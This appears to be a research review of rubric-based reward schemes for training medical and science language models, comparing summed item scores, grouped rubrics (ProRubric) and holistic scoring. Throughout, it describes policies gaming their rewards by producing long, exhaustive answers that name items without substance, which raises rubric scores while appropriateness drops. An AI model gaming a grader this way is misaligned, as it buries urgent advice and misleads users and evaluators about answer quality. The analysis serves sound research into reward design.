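
$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

The gain from improving on one item in a group depends on how likely the answer is to satisfy the other items, unlike when items are summed. The table uses three one-point items from the head-injury rubric, placed in a group worth three points. It gives the expected points gained when the policy's success rate on one item rises by ten percentage points.

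| Item | Current success | Gain in a sum | Gain in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists danger signs | 90% | 0.10 | 0.072 |
| Says someone should stay with him | 80% | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| Puts the urgent advice first | 30% | 0.10 | 0.216 |

The item that the policy usually misses is now worth three times as much as the easiest one. If the policy never put the urgent advice first, improving the other two items would earn nothing.

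Grouped items, like separate ones, do not penalize a fault that no item mentions. ProRubric therefore has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause. If an answer meets the condition in that clause, such as delaying urgent care, the group earns no points, whatever else the answer contains. The judge reads the paragraph and gives one verdict for the whole group.

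One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 items, worth 233 points, become four groups:

| Group | Points | Some grounds for failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | No advice to seek urgent evaluation; no advice about not eating or drinking |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless explanations; a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | No mention of CT scans of both regions |
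| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon; no closing summary of the safety advice |

Each group is worth the sum of its items' points, so the number of items still affects how much a group counts. The group for possible causes counts twice as much as the group for recognising the emergency. An answer that fails only the emergency group earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. An answer can still make up for failing one group with points from the others, but this now happens among four groups instead of 32 items.

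The result also depends on where the quality items go. These are the points for the two head-injury answers under three groupings:

| Grouping | Short answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency advice with both quality items (6 points); background (4) | 6 | 4 |
| Emergency advice (4); background (4); quality (2) | 6 | 8 |
| As in the first row, but with each background item split in two (6 and 8) | 6 | 8 |

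Putting quality in its own group gives the same scores as the plain sum. Grouping helps when it ties content to how the answer should present it, but a rubric writer can still undo the effect by splitting the items in another group.

### Results of training on groups

The main tests used three training runs of the smaller medical model for each reward. As before, appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, and coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score.

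| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

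Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that summing lost. The gain is unlikely to be chance, because the lowest of the three runs with grouped items (31.9) was above the highest run with summed items (28.4). ProRubric recovered 10.8 points, and coverage rose as well.

Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the strict rule doesn't seem to be the important part. A holistic score, which needs no groups or rewriting, also worked about as well. In the larger model, holistic scoring reached 47.6 and ProRubric 45.8, compared with 29.5 for adding up separate item scores. The paper claims only that the successful rewards avoid scoring each item separately and adding up the results, not that all-or-nothing scoring is better.

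ProRubric's answers were still long, averaging 9,800 characters. When both models had to stay under 2,048 tokens, a judge preferred ProRubric's medical answers to those of the model trained on sums in 83% of the pairs it could decide. The judges disagreed on whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

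Repeating the edit test with the other rewards helps to explain these results. Naming an item without analysis lowered the reward by 0.3 points with word-for-word groups and raised it by only 2.2 under ProRubric. The needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric, probably because of the failure clauses. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points with word-for-word groups and 2.2 under ProRubric. So the new rewards mostly removed the gain from empty mentions, but did much less to penalize leaving out important advice.

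The evidence from science is weaker. Training on sums had lowered science scores on the four general criteria by 11.2 points, and ProRubric recovered 7.5 of them. Word-for-word grouping, holistic scoring and rewriting the items one by one each recovered at most 3.2. The paper's explanation is that science items require substantive derivations, which overburden a judge who has to check many at once. Science rubrics are also much shorter, so there are fewer small items to combine. Under either explanation, ProRubric's advantage in science must come largely from its new text, which includes the failure clauses, and not just from combining the old items differently.

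### The price of strict rules

A strict group gives the same zero to a near miss as to a complete failure. In the car accident example, an answer that tells the user to go to hospital but doesn't advise against eating or drinking loses all 59 emergency points, just like an answer that never mentions a hospital.

One wrong verdict can have the same effect. If a judge checks items separately and errs on 8% of them independently, an answer that meets all eight items in a group has a 49% chance of losing the credit. ProRubric avoids this accumulation of errors by asking for a single verdict per group, but each group then becomes a compound question, and judges often pass answers that meet only part of it.

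Strict rules also give GRPO less training signal, because more sets contain only answers with the same reward. When ProRubric put the whole rubric in one group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets, which probably explains why coverage was lower.

*RuACT* (2026) shows why such ties are common. In medical training with Qwen3-4B, it classed 25% of prompt-item pairs as unreachable, meaning that the policy's ordinary answers never met the item, and another 36% as saturated. If unreachable items were spread at random, nine out of ten groups of eight items would contain at least one and could never earn credit. Unreachable items probably cluster, so the true share would be lower.

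The model can satisfy many of these items. When the prompt stated the unreachable item, the untrained model's success rate rose from 1% to 91%. *RuACT* therefore trains the policy to imitate answers written with the item in the prompt, provided they outscore all its ordinary answers. It also divides saturated items into finer ones that share the original item's points, which restores score differences between answers without giving the subject more weight. Giving partial credit for each group is a simpler way to soften the rule, and in the medical runs it hardly reduced appropriateness.

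### Missing penalties or adding up

The head-injury example shows how Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame missing penalties, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which blames summing the item scores, could both be right. Without the two quality items, the exhaustive answer meets the entire rubric, so no grouping of the items can put the short answer ahead. When those two items are included, the short answer still loses in a plain sum, and it wins only if the scoring rule stops other points from outweighing them.

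The strongest evidence against adding up item scores is that grouping the items, with their wording unchanged, improved appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test such a change, but they name adding targeted negative items as a next step. The success of holistic scoring fits either explanation, because a judge who gives the whole answer one mark can also deduct points for problems that no item covers, such as rambling or a buried warning.

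*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports an experiment close to the one Mahmoud and colleagues called for. The experiment added one item to every rubric, for whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the user. The item's weight was the rubric's original total weight divided by the number of ProRubric groups, so it counted at least a fifth as much as all the other items together.

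| | Without the new item | With the new item |
|---|---|---|
| Summed items | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The new item improved the summed model almost as much as word-for-word grouping did, and the two remedies worked better together than either did alone. This supports both explanations, although the comparison favors the new item because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. With GPT-5.6-luna as judge, the item raised the summed model's score by only 3.6 points, while word-for-word grouping raised it by about 8. The training judge also applied the item poorly. It marked the item unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged 52% of a sample of these verdicts unwarranted.

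Summing scores can explain only about 11 of the 28 points lost in appropriateness. ProRubric with a single group has no separate scores to add, yet its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Holistic scoring ended at almost the same level. The paper attributes ProRubric's remaining loss to addition between groups, but the single-group result makes this doubtful.

A more likely cause is that every version still gives higher scores to answers with more material. In another test on 35 medical answers, adding a large amount of relevant but unrequested material raised the summed reward by 41 points and the ProRubric reward by 49.
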